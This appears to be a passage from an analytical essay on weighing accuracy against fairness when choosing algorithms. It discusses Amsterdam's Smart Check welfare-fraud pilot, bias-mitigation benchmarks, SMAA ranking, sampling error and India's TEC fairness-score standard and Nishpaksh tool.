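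Other people also can't easily speak for those affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research on AI in decisions about welfare benefits, in which people who didn't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them to judge it correctly.

### Who decided in Amsterdam

Amsterdam had to make these decisions for Smart Check, an algorithm that picked welfare applications for investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of the investigations. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The algorithm used 15 facts about each applicant and learned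 from 3,400 past investigations.

Amsterdam officials chose one fairness measure for the city's welfare fraud algorithm, in effect giving it all the weight. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls this measure the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. The officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. They rejected the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (1 minus the precision) because they thought it had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable groups.

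The choice made a large difference to how biased the first version looked:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, but 70% more likely on the false positive rate (FPR). The city's measure, the false positive share, equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate. A group with a higher base rate has a smaller proportion of people who could be wrongly flagged, so its false positive share is lower for the same FPR. The figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. Those rates depend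 on city staff's judgement of which applications deserved investigation, which the city admitted was subjective. In the running example, algorithm A would score better on the city's measure, with a gap of .03 against .04 for B, although B has the same false positive rate in both groups.

The city consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. After the council's feedback, the city used fewer facts about applicants and removed age. But the council mainly objected to the experiment itself, writing in March 2022 that it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) described the council's input on the design and use of the algorithm as valuable, which is accurate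 but incomplete. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. The change nearly removed the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and increased the bias against full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

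The city then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The algorithm also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, on a Dutch government website, now lists Smart Check as out of use but still gives more equal treatment and better detection as advantages.

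Weights can only rank the algorithms on offer, and the Participation Council wanted none of them, so no choice of weights could have expressed its position. Surveys that ask people to choose between trade-offs have the same limitation. Before Bosri and colleagues asked about trade-offs, they asked how acceptable it was for a person or an algorithm to make the decision. For hiring, 76% found a human decision acceptable and 44% found an automated one acceptable.

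An agency could also score its existing staff on the same measures. Amsterdam had done this before the pilot and found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to Lighthouse Reports, the comparison was no longer possible during the pilot because the algorithm had taken over the caseworkers' screening. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to having caseworkers do the screening.

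## How much do rankings change when priorities change?

Suppose the agency scores A, B and C on the share correct and one fairness gap,

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{share correct} - (1-w) \times \text{gap},$$

and tries every w from 0 (only the gap counts) to 1 (only accuracy counts). A is the most accurate, so it wins when w is close to 1. It overtakes a less accurate rival with a smaller gap at the weight

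$$w^* = \frac{\text{difference in gap}}{\text{difference in gap} + \text{difference in accuracy}}.$$

With the true positive gap, A overtakes B at about .82, the weight calculated earlier for someone who is indifferent between them.

| Gap in the score | Winner at low w | Switch-over weight | Winner at high w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision gap | A | none | A |
| True positive gap | B | .82 | A |
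| Selection gap | C | .82 | A |
| Average of the three | B | .65 | A |

In this example, the choice of fairness measure matters more than small differences in weight. At w = .5, each algorithm wins with one of the three gaps, while changing w between 0 and .8 doesn't change the winner in any of the first three rows. A committee would therefore gain little from debating whether accuracy deserves 50% or 60% of the weight before it had chosen a gap.

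That would not hold if the agency's weight were close to a switch-over. At w = .80 the three gaps give three different winners, but at w = .84 A wins with all of them. A weight of .82 makes a point of accuracy worth only about 4.5 points of gap. The two sets of fixed anchors considered earlier made it worth 2.5 and 10 points, which correspond to weights of .71 and .91, on opposite sides of the switch-over.

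The choice of measure also matters more because the gaps don't rise and fall together. A has the smallest precision gap but the largest selection gap. This is partly because the base rates differ, which keeps the gaps from all closing at once.

### Do fairness metrics agree on real data?

Early comparisons suggested that many fairness measures rank algorithms similarly. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran a range of algorithms on five data sets about hiring, credit, income and reoffending. Many of the fairness measures correlated strongly, so a method that did well on one often did well on another. A 2021 paper also called *Fair Enough* applied 30 metrics to seven data sets, grouped correlated metrics into clusters, and proposed using only one from each cluster. An agency's choice between two metrics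 in the same cluster probably matters little. But two metrics that correlate strongly across many algorithms can still rank the best two or three differently, and those are the ones an agency chooses between.

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure the disagreement itself. The experiment used FaceNet, a face recognition model, to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs came from a public collection without demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). The proposed index compares metrics two at a time, and for each pair it calculates two quantities:

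- D, the average difference between the two metrics' values for a group, after min-max scaling
- R, the average difference between the ranks that the two metrics give a group

The index is the average of αD + (1 − α)R over all pairs of metrics, with α = .5. It was between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet, depending on the threshold for a match, and between .99 and 1.05 for a second model, ArcFace. Alsayed treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

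The published figures for the four groups don't support this reading. All three metrics rank the groups in the same order from best to worst. The first group, for example, has the highest accuracy and the lowest false positive and false negative rates. The formula gives an index of .91 for these figures as published, but .02 if we first reverse accuracy so that a higher number is worse on all three metrics. The formula includes no such reversal, so much of the reported disagreement may come from comparing a measure where higher is better with two where lower is better.

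The index also depends on a weight, α, whose effect Alsayed left for later work. D can't exceed 1, but R can reach 2 with four groups. With the unreversed figures, an α of .1 gives 1.25 and an α of .9 gives .57, so the choice of α alone determines whether the disagreement counts as substantial. An agency needs to know whether metrics rank algorithms alike, but even a sound version of the index would only show whether they rank groups alike.

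### Comparisons of methods for reducing bias

Better evidence comes from experiments that compare ways of making algorithms fairer. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) studied sample weights, which set how much each past case counts in training and are separate from the weights in an overall score. They compared equal weights, weights calculated from how common each combination of group and outcome is, and weights evolved over 50 generations by a search that keeps the best sets and recombines them. Each approach produced many models with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. To compare the approaches without choosing a w, they measured the area that each set of trade-offs covers on a graph of accuracy and fairness.

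They did this on 11 data sets, two of them about depression after childbirth, with two measures of accuracy and two of fairness. The fairness measures were the selection gap and the largest difference between a group's false negative rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the share of positives in the group. The table shows the number of data sets on which the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives.

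| Accuracy measure | Selection gap | False negative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 10 | 2 |
| AUC | 7 | 5 |

Evolved weights won 12 times with each accuracy measure, but 17 times with the selection gap and only 7 with the false negative measure. In a statistical model of all the results, the advantage of evolved weights also depended on the fairness measure, with no clear sign that it depended on the accuracy measure. Saini and colleagues suggest that the selection gap is easier to improve because a model can narrow it by making outcomes worse for every group. If so, some of the ten wins may be undesirable.

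Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 methods on seven sets of images, using over 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They compared each method with an ordinary model that they had tuned carefully. Many of the methods did not reliably beat it, and none was best throughout. On HAM10000, a set of 10,000 images of skin lesions, the task was to detect malignant ones, and the groups were younger and older patients. Three of the methods show how much depends on the fairness measure (all figures are percentages):

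| Method | AUC | Difference in AUC between groups | Parity of selection rates (100 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Mimicking | **89.54** | **3.04** | 78.41 |
| OxonFair | 88.46 | 5.46 | 99.34 |
| MCDP | 82.96 | 3.10 | **99.58** |

We can score all the methods with the formula used for A, B and C. When the gap is the difference in AUC, Bias Mimicking ranks first at every weight. When the gap is the shortfall in parity, MCDP ranks first for w below .04, OxonFair from .04 to .95, and Bias Mimicking above .95. As with A, B and C, almost any change in the weight matters less than changing how the gap is measured.

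OxonFair's apparent success needs a further check, because OxonFair and MCDP both score above 99 for equal error rates as well as for equal selection rates. If malignant lesions are more common in one age group, an algorithm can equalise both only by flagging harmless and malignant lesions equally often, which would make its flags useless. The AUC would not show this, because it doesn't depend on which lesions the algorithm flags.

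Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images and wasn't designed to reduce bias. It was more accurate than the tuned ordinary model on all seven data sets. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose on six and was unchanged on the seventh, which supports the recommendation. But the gap between the groups widened on five, because the better-served group gained more. Most of these differences are small, but someone who judges fairness by the worst-served group would reach the opposite conclusion about RandAugment from someone who judges it by the gap.

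The size of a gap also doesn't show which groups became worse off when it narrowed. According to *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), earlier studies of images and text found that mitigation methods usually made results worse for both groups. In the paper's own tests of eight methods on tabular data, the methods instead raised selection rates and true positive rates for the disadvantaged group and lowered them for the other. Users cannot express a preference between these two ways of narrowing the gap by changing the weight on it.

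*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent comparison on tabular data, with 5,440 models trained using seven methods and an ordinary model on 136 combinations of a data set and a sensitive attribute. Three methods tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably across combinations. One of the three, which learns a new representation of the data, sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Many of the changes in accuracy or fairness were no larger than .01, so some of the differences in rank are between methods that had almost no effect.

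In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), however, the weight hardly affects which method wins. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six data sets, mostly from the US census bureau. They compared more complicated methods with a simple one called postprocessing, which takes a finished model and sets a separate threshold for each group. For each data set, they postprocessed only the most accurate model available, allowing anything from no gap in error rates to the model's full original gap. At every size of gap, the postprocessed model matched or beat all the others. Someone who cares mostly about accuracy and someone who cares mostly about equal error rates would therefore use the same method and differ only over the thresholds.

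Cruz and Hardt blame two mistakes for earlier findings that other methods were better. Researchers had compared methods built on underlying models of different quality, and methods that closed the gap completely with methods that closed it only partly. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" a fair model by resetting its thresholds for accuracy alone, which shows how good its underlying predictions are. Simson and colleagues made no such adjustment, so part of the instability they found may reflect these mistakes. Cruz and Hardt's result covers only accuracy and error rates on data in tables, and they don't claim that it extends to images or text. An agency would still have to decide which fairness measure to use and where on the range to set the thresholds.

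### Reporting how far a ranking depends on the weights

An agency can publish its ranking with the range of weights for which the ranking holds. It can start by removing every algorithm that isn't Pareto-optimal on the chosen measures. If those measures are just accuracy and the precision gap, for example, A is the only algorithm left, and the agency doesn't need to discuss weights.

The next step is to map which algorithm scores highest for each combination of weights. With two measures, the map is a line divided at the switch-over weights, as in the table at the start. With three, it is a triangle, because the weights add up to 1, and it is still easy to read. With four or more, the map has too many dimensions to draw usefully.

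Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Risto Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, deals with longer lists by drawing weights at random. Each draw produces a ranking, and after thousands of draws the analyst reports how often each option came first, second and so on. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, describe the standard results:

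- The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which an option takes a given position.
- The central weight vector is the average of the weights that put an option first.
- The confidence factor is the probability that an option really comes first with its own central weights. It is below 1 only if the option's results on the measures are themselves uncertain.

The shares for A, B and C can be calculated exactly. Suppose the agency uses four measures: the share correct, the selection gap, the true positive gap and the precision gap. Suppose it also treats every combination of weights as equally likely.

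| | Comes first | Accuracy | Selection gap | True positive gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | .35 | .11 | .09 | .46 |
| B | 53% | .23 | .18 | .36 | .23 |
| C | 26% | .22 | .50 | .15 | .13 |

The last four columns show the central weights, which let the agency work backwards from an algorithm to the priorities that would justify it. The typical supporter of A cares more about the precision gap than about accuracy, which is not obvious from the original results.

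The 53% is not a 53% chance that B is best, because the leader changes under two other reasonable set-ups. If the agency leaves out the precision gap, C comes first in 52% of draws, B in 44% and A in 4%. If it keeps all four measures but gives accuracy at least half the weight, A comes first in 45%, B in 37% and C in 18%.

There is no neutral way to draw the weights, either. With accuracy and the true positive gap alone, B comes first in 82% of draws if w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agency instead draws the exchange rate, with a point of accuracy equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 points of gap, B comes first in only 44%. The analysis is most useful after people have ruled out the weights that nobody would defend. If one algorithm then comes first in nearly every draw, the committee no longer needs to debate the weights.

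Pelegrina and Pelissari's extension, SMAA-Fair, gives more influence to draws whose rankings are fairer to groups of options. They tried it on 179 countries, ranked by forest area, carbon emissions, life expectancy and income, and sought fair representation for developing economies in the top 20. The Solomon Islands' share of first places rose from 6.7% to 14.8% with one of their fairness measures. Sweden's also rose, from 29.5% to 40.0%, because it often came first in the fairer rankings.

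An agency comparing algorithms needs a different kind of fairness from this. The people the algorithms make predictions about belong to groups with a claim to equal representation, and the fairness gaps already take account of those people. Algorithms A, B and C don't belong to such groups themselves.

Pelegrina and Pelissari warn that a final ranking based on the draws can place an option above one that beats it on every criterion, and they accept this for the sake of fairness. An agency can avoid the problem by ranking options by average position, one of the two methods they use. An option that beats another on every criterion ranks above it in every draw, so it also has a better average position, even if some draws count more than others.

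### Sampling error

The analysis so far varies the weights but treats the results for A, B and C as fixed, although they are estimates from 1,000 people. The standard error is about .013 for the share correct and about .047 for the true positive gap. The second is nearly four times as large because the gap uses only the 400 actual positives and is the difference between two uncertain rates. C's gap of .073 is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so B's advantage over C on this measure could be due to chance.

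In 2018, Friedler and colleagues found that fairness results shifted with the random split of the data into training and test sets. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, split a German credit dataset in 10,000 different ways and found that fairness results varied more than accuracy did. They propose to start from the four counts for each group, simulate many sets of true rates that could plausibly have produced them, and recalculate every measure for each set. The user decides what difference is too small to matter. The method then gives the probabilities that the two algorithms are practically equivalent, that the first is better on every measure, and that the second is better on every measure.

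The same idea works for an overall score. With the true positive gap and w = .75, B scores .570 and A scores .554. If we allow for sampling error and treat the two algorithms' errors as independent, the probability that B's true score is higher is only about 63%. This probability is low partly because B's observed gap is exactly zero, so its true gap can only be the same or wider.

Small groups make this much worse. Suppose group 2 had 100 people instead of 500, with the same rates, so that B correctly flagged 21 of its 30 positives. At w = .75, B would still lead, by .565 to .551. But if B had flagged only 19, its score would fall to .546 and A would lead. The standard error of that count is about 2.5 people, so a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

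*Fairness Theatre* (2026) gives a real case from a study of early warning systems controlled by vendors. The test data included 42 people of unknown gender. The original system had a true positive rate of .667 for this group, and a correction method called GetFair raised it to .722. The 95% intervals, .44 to .88 and .50 to .92, overlap almost entirely. The published rates fit a group with 18 positives, in which case the whole improvement is one more person correctly flagged. The false positive rate rose from .125 to .417, or from 3 people to 10. The intervals also don't include how much the methods would change if someone retrained them on other data.

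Checking more groups doesn't solve the problem, because the groups get smaller. The number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes (*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, 2025). Four attributes with three values each make 81 groups, so 1,000 people would give an average of 12 in each. An algorithm's largest gap across these groups would be wide by chance alone, and a score based on that gap would mostly rank algorithms by luck. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) found that rankings of language models often became unstable when a fairness test mentioned more sensitive attributes. Its tests add the attributes to the questions instead of dividing a fixed sample of people, so small groups are not the obvious explanation, and the models may treat combinations of attributes differently.

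Even with the uncertainty reported, the agency still has to decide what to do. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that most work on uncertain fairness metrics reports an interval or a probability but gives no rule for when to correct an algorithm, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. For the agency choosing between A and B at w = .75, collecting more data would probably help more than further discussion of the weight, since four times as many people would halve the standard errors.

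## What happened when a national standard reduced fairness to one number?

So far the agency has designed its own score. India has a national standard that provides a ready-made one, but it covers only fairness, not accuracy. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's telecommunications department, published the voluntary standard, 57050:2023, in July 2023. Nobody seems to have published a rating under it for an AI system in actual use. According to OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI*, governments, businesses and non-profit organisations can use the standard to show their commitment to fairness.

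Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe its three steps:

1. **Risk.** A questionnaire sorts the system into high, medium or low risk of bias.
2. **Metrics and thresholds.** The assessor picks fairness metrics that suit the use, such as the selection gap or the true positive gap, and decides how large each may be.
3. **Testing.** The assessor measures the system and combines the results into a Bias Index for each protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex) and one Fairness Score for the whole system.

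The standard mainly covers algorithms that learn from labelled examples in tables, as A, B and C would.

### The consultation

Both scores come from *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022). Avinash Agarwal, a TEC official, and his two co-authors wanted independent auditors to certify AI systems for fairness, much as auditors already certify websites for security. Because different users check different metrics, they proposed a single scale on which anyone could compare systems.

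TEC began consulting the public in February 2022. It called the assessment voluntary in its announcement, reprinted in Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*, but added that fairness checks would become a legal requirement where courts or government services used AI. India's technology trade association, nasscom (2022), replied that fairness has no agreed definition and that the concept wasn't yet clear enough for even a voluntary standard.

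BSA, a lobby group for software companies such as Microsoft and IBM, objected to the scoring. In March 2022 it pointed out that an algorithm generally can't satisfy all the fairness metrics at once, and asked TEC to explain how to choose among them instead of endorsing any. TEC released a draft that December. BSA (2023) complained that the draft prescribed how to test and score even though it accepted that the right metrics depend on context. BSA also wanted the standard to cover only high-risk systems and to rely on self-assessment, because no professional body trains or governs AI auditors. It worried that regulators in some sectors would require certificates, which would in effect make the voluntary standard mandatory there.

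BSA unsurprisingly preferred self-assessment, since its members would have to pay for the audits. But the theorems about unequal base rates show that BSA was right about the metrics. By then nasscom had softened its position. In its response to the draft (nasscom 2023), it called TEC's approach good and suggested labels that would show the public a system's score. It also asked TEC to try the draft on the government's own AI, such as the Digi Yatra system for air passengers. The final standard kept the combined scores.

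### The two formulas

Write M for the value of a fairness metric and M* for its ideal value, which is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. With n metrics, the Bias Index of a protected attribute i is

$$\text{BI}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij}-M^*_j\right)^2}.$$

With m protected attributes, the Fairness Score is

$$\text{FS} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{BI}_i^2}.$$

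This is a distance from an ideal point, like the earlier square-root version, but with the ideal fixed in advance. Agarwal and colleagues count a system as fair if it scores at least .9, and as unbiased on one attribute if its Bias Index for that attribute is at most .1.

They use five metrics: the selection gap, the ratio of the groups' selection rates (called disparate impact), the true positive gap, the false positive gap, and the average of those last two gaps. Here are the scores for the running example, with the selection rates taken from each algorithm's flags and group 2's rate divided by group 1's:

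| Algorithm | Fairness Score |
|---|---|
| A | .72 |
| B | .89 |
| C | .92 |
| One that makes no mistakes | .80 |
| One that flags everyone | 1.00 |

C passes and B narrowly fails. The perfect predictor also fails, because unequal base rates give it a selection gap. Flagging everyone earns a perfect score, which is a familiar weakness of fairness measures based on gaps between groups. Leaving out accuracy is reasonable in a rating of fairness alone, but a buyer who chose the highest-scoring system here would get the worst one.

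The formula weights the five metrics equally, but they involve only three comparisons between the groups. It counts the selection rates twice, as a difference and as a ratio, and it counts the two error gaps separately and again in an average. It omits the precision gap, so having the smallest one doesn't improve A's score.

Squaring then changes the weights further. A gap of .20 counts as much as four gaps of .10, which may suit people who think large gaps are disproportionately harmful. But squaring also gives more weight to ratios, which tend to lie further from their ideal. B's selection rates differ by .10, but their ratio is .22 short of 1. After squaring, the ratio counts almost five times as much as the difference, although both compare the same two rates.

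Averaging can also hide a gap. Suppose an algorithm has a true positive gap of .20, as A does, and no gap in selection rates or false positive rates. Its Bias Index is exactly .10, so it passes. Agarwal and colleagues also tell auditors to check each metric separately against a tolerance of 10%, and this algorithm would fail that check. They don't say what an auditor should do when the check and the score give different results.

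### The original experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the score on seven cases drawn from three public data sets about income, credit and insurance. In each case they trained a model on 85% of the data and tested it on the rest. They calculated the selection gap and the ratio from the outcomes recorded in the training data, and the other three metrics from the model's predictions. The Fairness Score therefore combines measures of the data with measures of the model.

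This matters most when someone balances the data by adding or removing records until both groups have the same share of favourable outcomes. The first two metrics then reach their ideal values whatever the model does. After Agarwal and colleagues balanced the income data by race, the true positive gap between white people and everyone else widened from .005 to .099, but the Bias Index for race fell from .19 to .05. The index would have doubled, from .03 to .06, if it had been calculated from the three prediction metrics alone.

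The same thing happened with the credit data. The table compares the published scores with scores recalculated from the three prediction metrics:

| Case | Published score | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, original data | .896 | .896 |
| Credit, balanced by sex | **.914** | .888 |
| Insurance, original data | .888 | **.991** |

Balancing the credit data gave the model a passing score, even though the gap between the sexes widened from .068 to .089 in true positive rate and from .133 to .167 in false positive rate. The average of the two gaps fell from .101 to .039 because they now favoured different sexes and partly cancelled out.

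These differences are also small given how few people were tested. The original credit data set has 1,000 records, so the test set had about 150 people, perhaps 45 of them bad risks. With so few people, a false positive gap has a standard error of about .15, roughly as large as the gap itself.

The insurance model, which predicts which customers want vehicle insurance, failed for a different reason. The published difference and ratio imply that about 13.8% of men and 10.4% of women in the data were interested. The difference is only 3.4 points, but the ratio is .75 and supplies 98% of the squared total. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the data show no significant gender bias, although the score is below their own pass line. A ratio of .75 would also fail the four-fifths rule, so one could defend either verdict. But the verdict shouldn't depend on which outcome we label favourable. If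 we choose "not interested", the ratio becomes 1.04, the score rises to .98, and the model passes.

Developers may refuse to share their training data, in which case the procedure skips the first two metrics and the certificate has to note this. Without those metrics, the insurance model would pass and the balanced credit model would fail, if the auditor's test data gave similar results. A company that knew its own figures could use them to decide what to share.

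Changing the list of protected attributes can also raise the score. When Agarwal and colleagues balanced the income data by marital status, the Bias Indices were .165 for race, .069 for gender and .063 for marital status, and the Fairness Score was .891. Adding a fourth attribute on which the model had no bias would raise the score to .905, which is a pass, even though the Bias Index for race would still be .165. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, asking who should decide which attributes to protect and warning that someone could manipulate the choice of privileged group.

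### Nishpaksh and its COMPAS test

In November 2023 TEC signed an agreement with the university IIIT-Delhi to work on bias and fairness in AI (India Education Diary, *Telecommunication Engineering Centre and Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Forge MoU*). The university now hosts Nishpaksh, a free tool for carrying out the standard's three steps. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal's *Nishpaksh* (2026) describes it as the first open-source tool that complies with the standard. Agarwal is the TEC official who helped to invent the score. IndiaAI, a government programme, funded the work.

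They demonstrated the tool on the COMPAS data with three models. They trained a "fair" baseline with a constraint meant to equalise selection rates. The other two had no such constraint, and used race and gender respectively. These are the published results:

| Metric | Baseline | Race model | Gender model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection difference | .187 | .106 | −.287 |
| Ratio of selection rates, minus 1 | .753 | .368 | −.699 |
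| True positive difference | .226 | .094 | −.368 |
| Average odds difference | .176 | .074 | −.273 |
| Equalized odds | .176 | .074 | .273 |

The tool's formula for the Bias Index looks the same as the original, but M* is now the baseline model's value instead of the ideal one. Prakash and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the formula, which makes the change easy to overlook. The next table shows the values each version gives, all calculated from the published results.

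| M* | Baseline's Bias Index | Race model's | Gender model's | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's values | 0 | .20 | .76 | .44 |
| Ideal values | .38 | .18 | .41 | .68 |

The "fair" baseline is about twice as biased as the race model when measured from the ideal, and it is worse on all five metrics. So the race model's index of .20 in the first row is a penalty for being fairer than the baseline. A model with no gaps would score even worse, at .38, and only a model with exactly the baseline's gaps could get a perfect score.

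Prakash and colleagues write that the baseline comes closest to ideal parity, but their table contradicts this. The difference and the ratio imply that the baseline selects about 44% of one group and 25% of the other, which is strange for a model trained to select both equally. The results would make more sense if someone had accidentally swapped the first two columns.

There is also only one baseline column, although any model has one set of gaps by race and another by sex. At least one of the two comparisons must therefore be between a racial gap and a gap between sexes. And since the two indices describe different models, the Fairness Score of .44 isn't a rating of either model.

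The ratio again dominates, accounting for 73% of the gender model's squared total in the first row. This is partly because the baseline's ratio is above 1 and the gender model's is below 1, which puts them 1.45 apart. The result also depends on which group's rate is the denominator. The 2022 paper divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, while the printed formula in *Nishpaksh* does the opposite. Inverting the gender model's ratio of .30 would give 3.32 and raise the model's Bias Index, measured from the ideal, from .41 to 1.07, which would make a Fairness Score based on gender alone negative.

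The equalized odds row can't be right. The printed formula adds the absolute values of the two error gaps, so the result must be at least twice the size of the average odds difference. The published figures are exactly half the correct values of .352, .148 and .546. Correcting them barely affects the results, and the Fairness Score in the first row is still .44. But the row shows how much signs matter when M* isn't zero. The last two rows differ only by one minus sign, yet the gender model is .449 away from the baseline on one and .097 away on the other.

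Parts of Nishpaksh are still useful. It also reports accuracy, gives results for each group, and can calculate 95% confidence intervals, all of which would help an agency more than the combined score. But the errors show that even one of the score's inventors could publish a test of it in which the reference model was less fair than a model it was supposed to expose as unfair.

### Use of the standard since 2023

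Two and a half years after TEC published the standard, Prakash and colleagues wrote that practical tools for applying it "remain largely absent". In 2026, AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for AI resources, showed 1,100 views of their own tool, Nishpaksh, but only four downloads. The download count excludes anyone who got the code from GitHub, where it is also available.

In late 2024, TEC also consulted on a voluntary standard for rating the robustness of AI in telecoms networks, according to *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene proposed extending the fairness standard to images, text and large language models. One of their suggestions for text is to test systems by swapping gendered words, as Dynaboard did.

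A binding rule could still come from another regulator. On 30 October 2026 India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, published draft guidelines on responsible AI and invited comments until 27 November. According to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), they are meant to apply the government's general AI principles, which include fairness, to telecoms companies. Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026) lists the main measures as board-approved AI policies, risk classification, human oversight and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and does not include a fairness score among them.

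## Should there be a single score at all?

The agency has to adopt A, B, C or nothing, and its choice implies something about its priorities. If it adopts B instead of A because of the selection gap, it gives up .3 points of accuracy for each point of gap it removes. If another department prefers B to C because B is more accurate, that department is unwilling to give up .1 points of accuracy for the same reduction. Both may have good reasons. The stakes may differ, or they may think that a point matters more when the gap is wide. But nobody is likely to ask for those reasons until someone calculates the two rates and compares them.

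The main argument for a score is that people make trade-offs anyway, and others can inspect and contest a weight once it is written down. Unexamined weights are common. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how self-driving cars choose a path by minimising a weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and nobody claims that they express a defensible view of how to distribute risk. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes how the move to algorithms in organ transplants put utilitarian considerations first, apparently with little public debate. Both cases also show that a formula doesn't start a debate unless someone publishes the weights and explains them.

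### When neither algorithm is better

Anyone who gives algorithms a single overall score assumes that, for any two of them, either one is better or they are equally good. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Kinney's theorem can't rule out incommensurable algorithms, because Kinney assumes that a number represents the overall value of each algorithm.

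The usual way to detect incommensurability is the small-improvement test. Suppose the agency considers only accuracy and the selection gap, and after long discussion can say only that a point of accuracy is worth between 2 and 5 points of gap. The break-even rate between A and C is 4.55, so the agency has no preference between them. The supplier then improves C so that it makes two more correct predictions with the same gap. This raises the break-even rate to 4.72, which is still within the range, so the agency has no preference between A and the improved C. If A and C had been equally good, the improved C would have been better than A, so they aren't equally good, even though neither is better.

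The agency can still produce a partial ranking. C ranks above B whenever a point of accuracy is worth less than 10 points of gap, which is true across the whole range. A can't be ranked against either B or C. The agency can therefore drop B and concentrate on A and C.

A list of Pareto-optimal algorithms is less informative, since it would include all three. As Wang points out, such a list doesn't show whether the options are equally good or incommensurable, or even whether one is obviously better. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal if each counts as an objective.

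A defender of scores might reply that the agency has an exact exchange rate but doesn't know it. If so, the agency still couldn't defend a rate of 4.6 over one of 4.5. Wang also rejects this minority view, using Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Even if the student had known exactly what each choice would achieve, he might have found neither better.

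Another reply is that people can compare values that look incomparable. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. The survey shows that people can answer these questions, but not that their answers are precise enough to settle a close case, or whose answers should count. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence (2021)* argues that when stakeholders have different interests and unequal power, weighing incommensurable options becomes a political matter.

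The agency still has to choose even when values are incommensurable. Wang thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting to do so in a grave choice, where people should deliberate until they form a preference. A weight chosen through such deliberation records a decision rather than a preference the agency already had.

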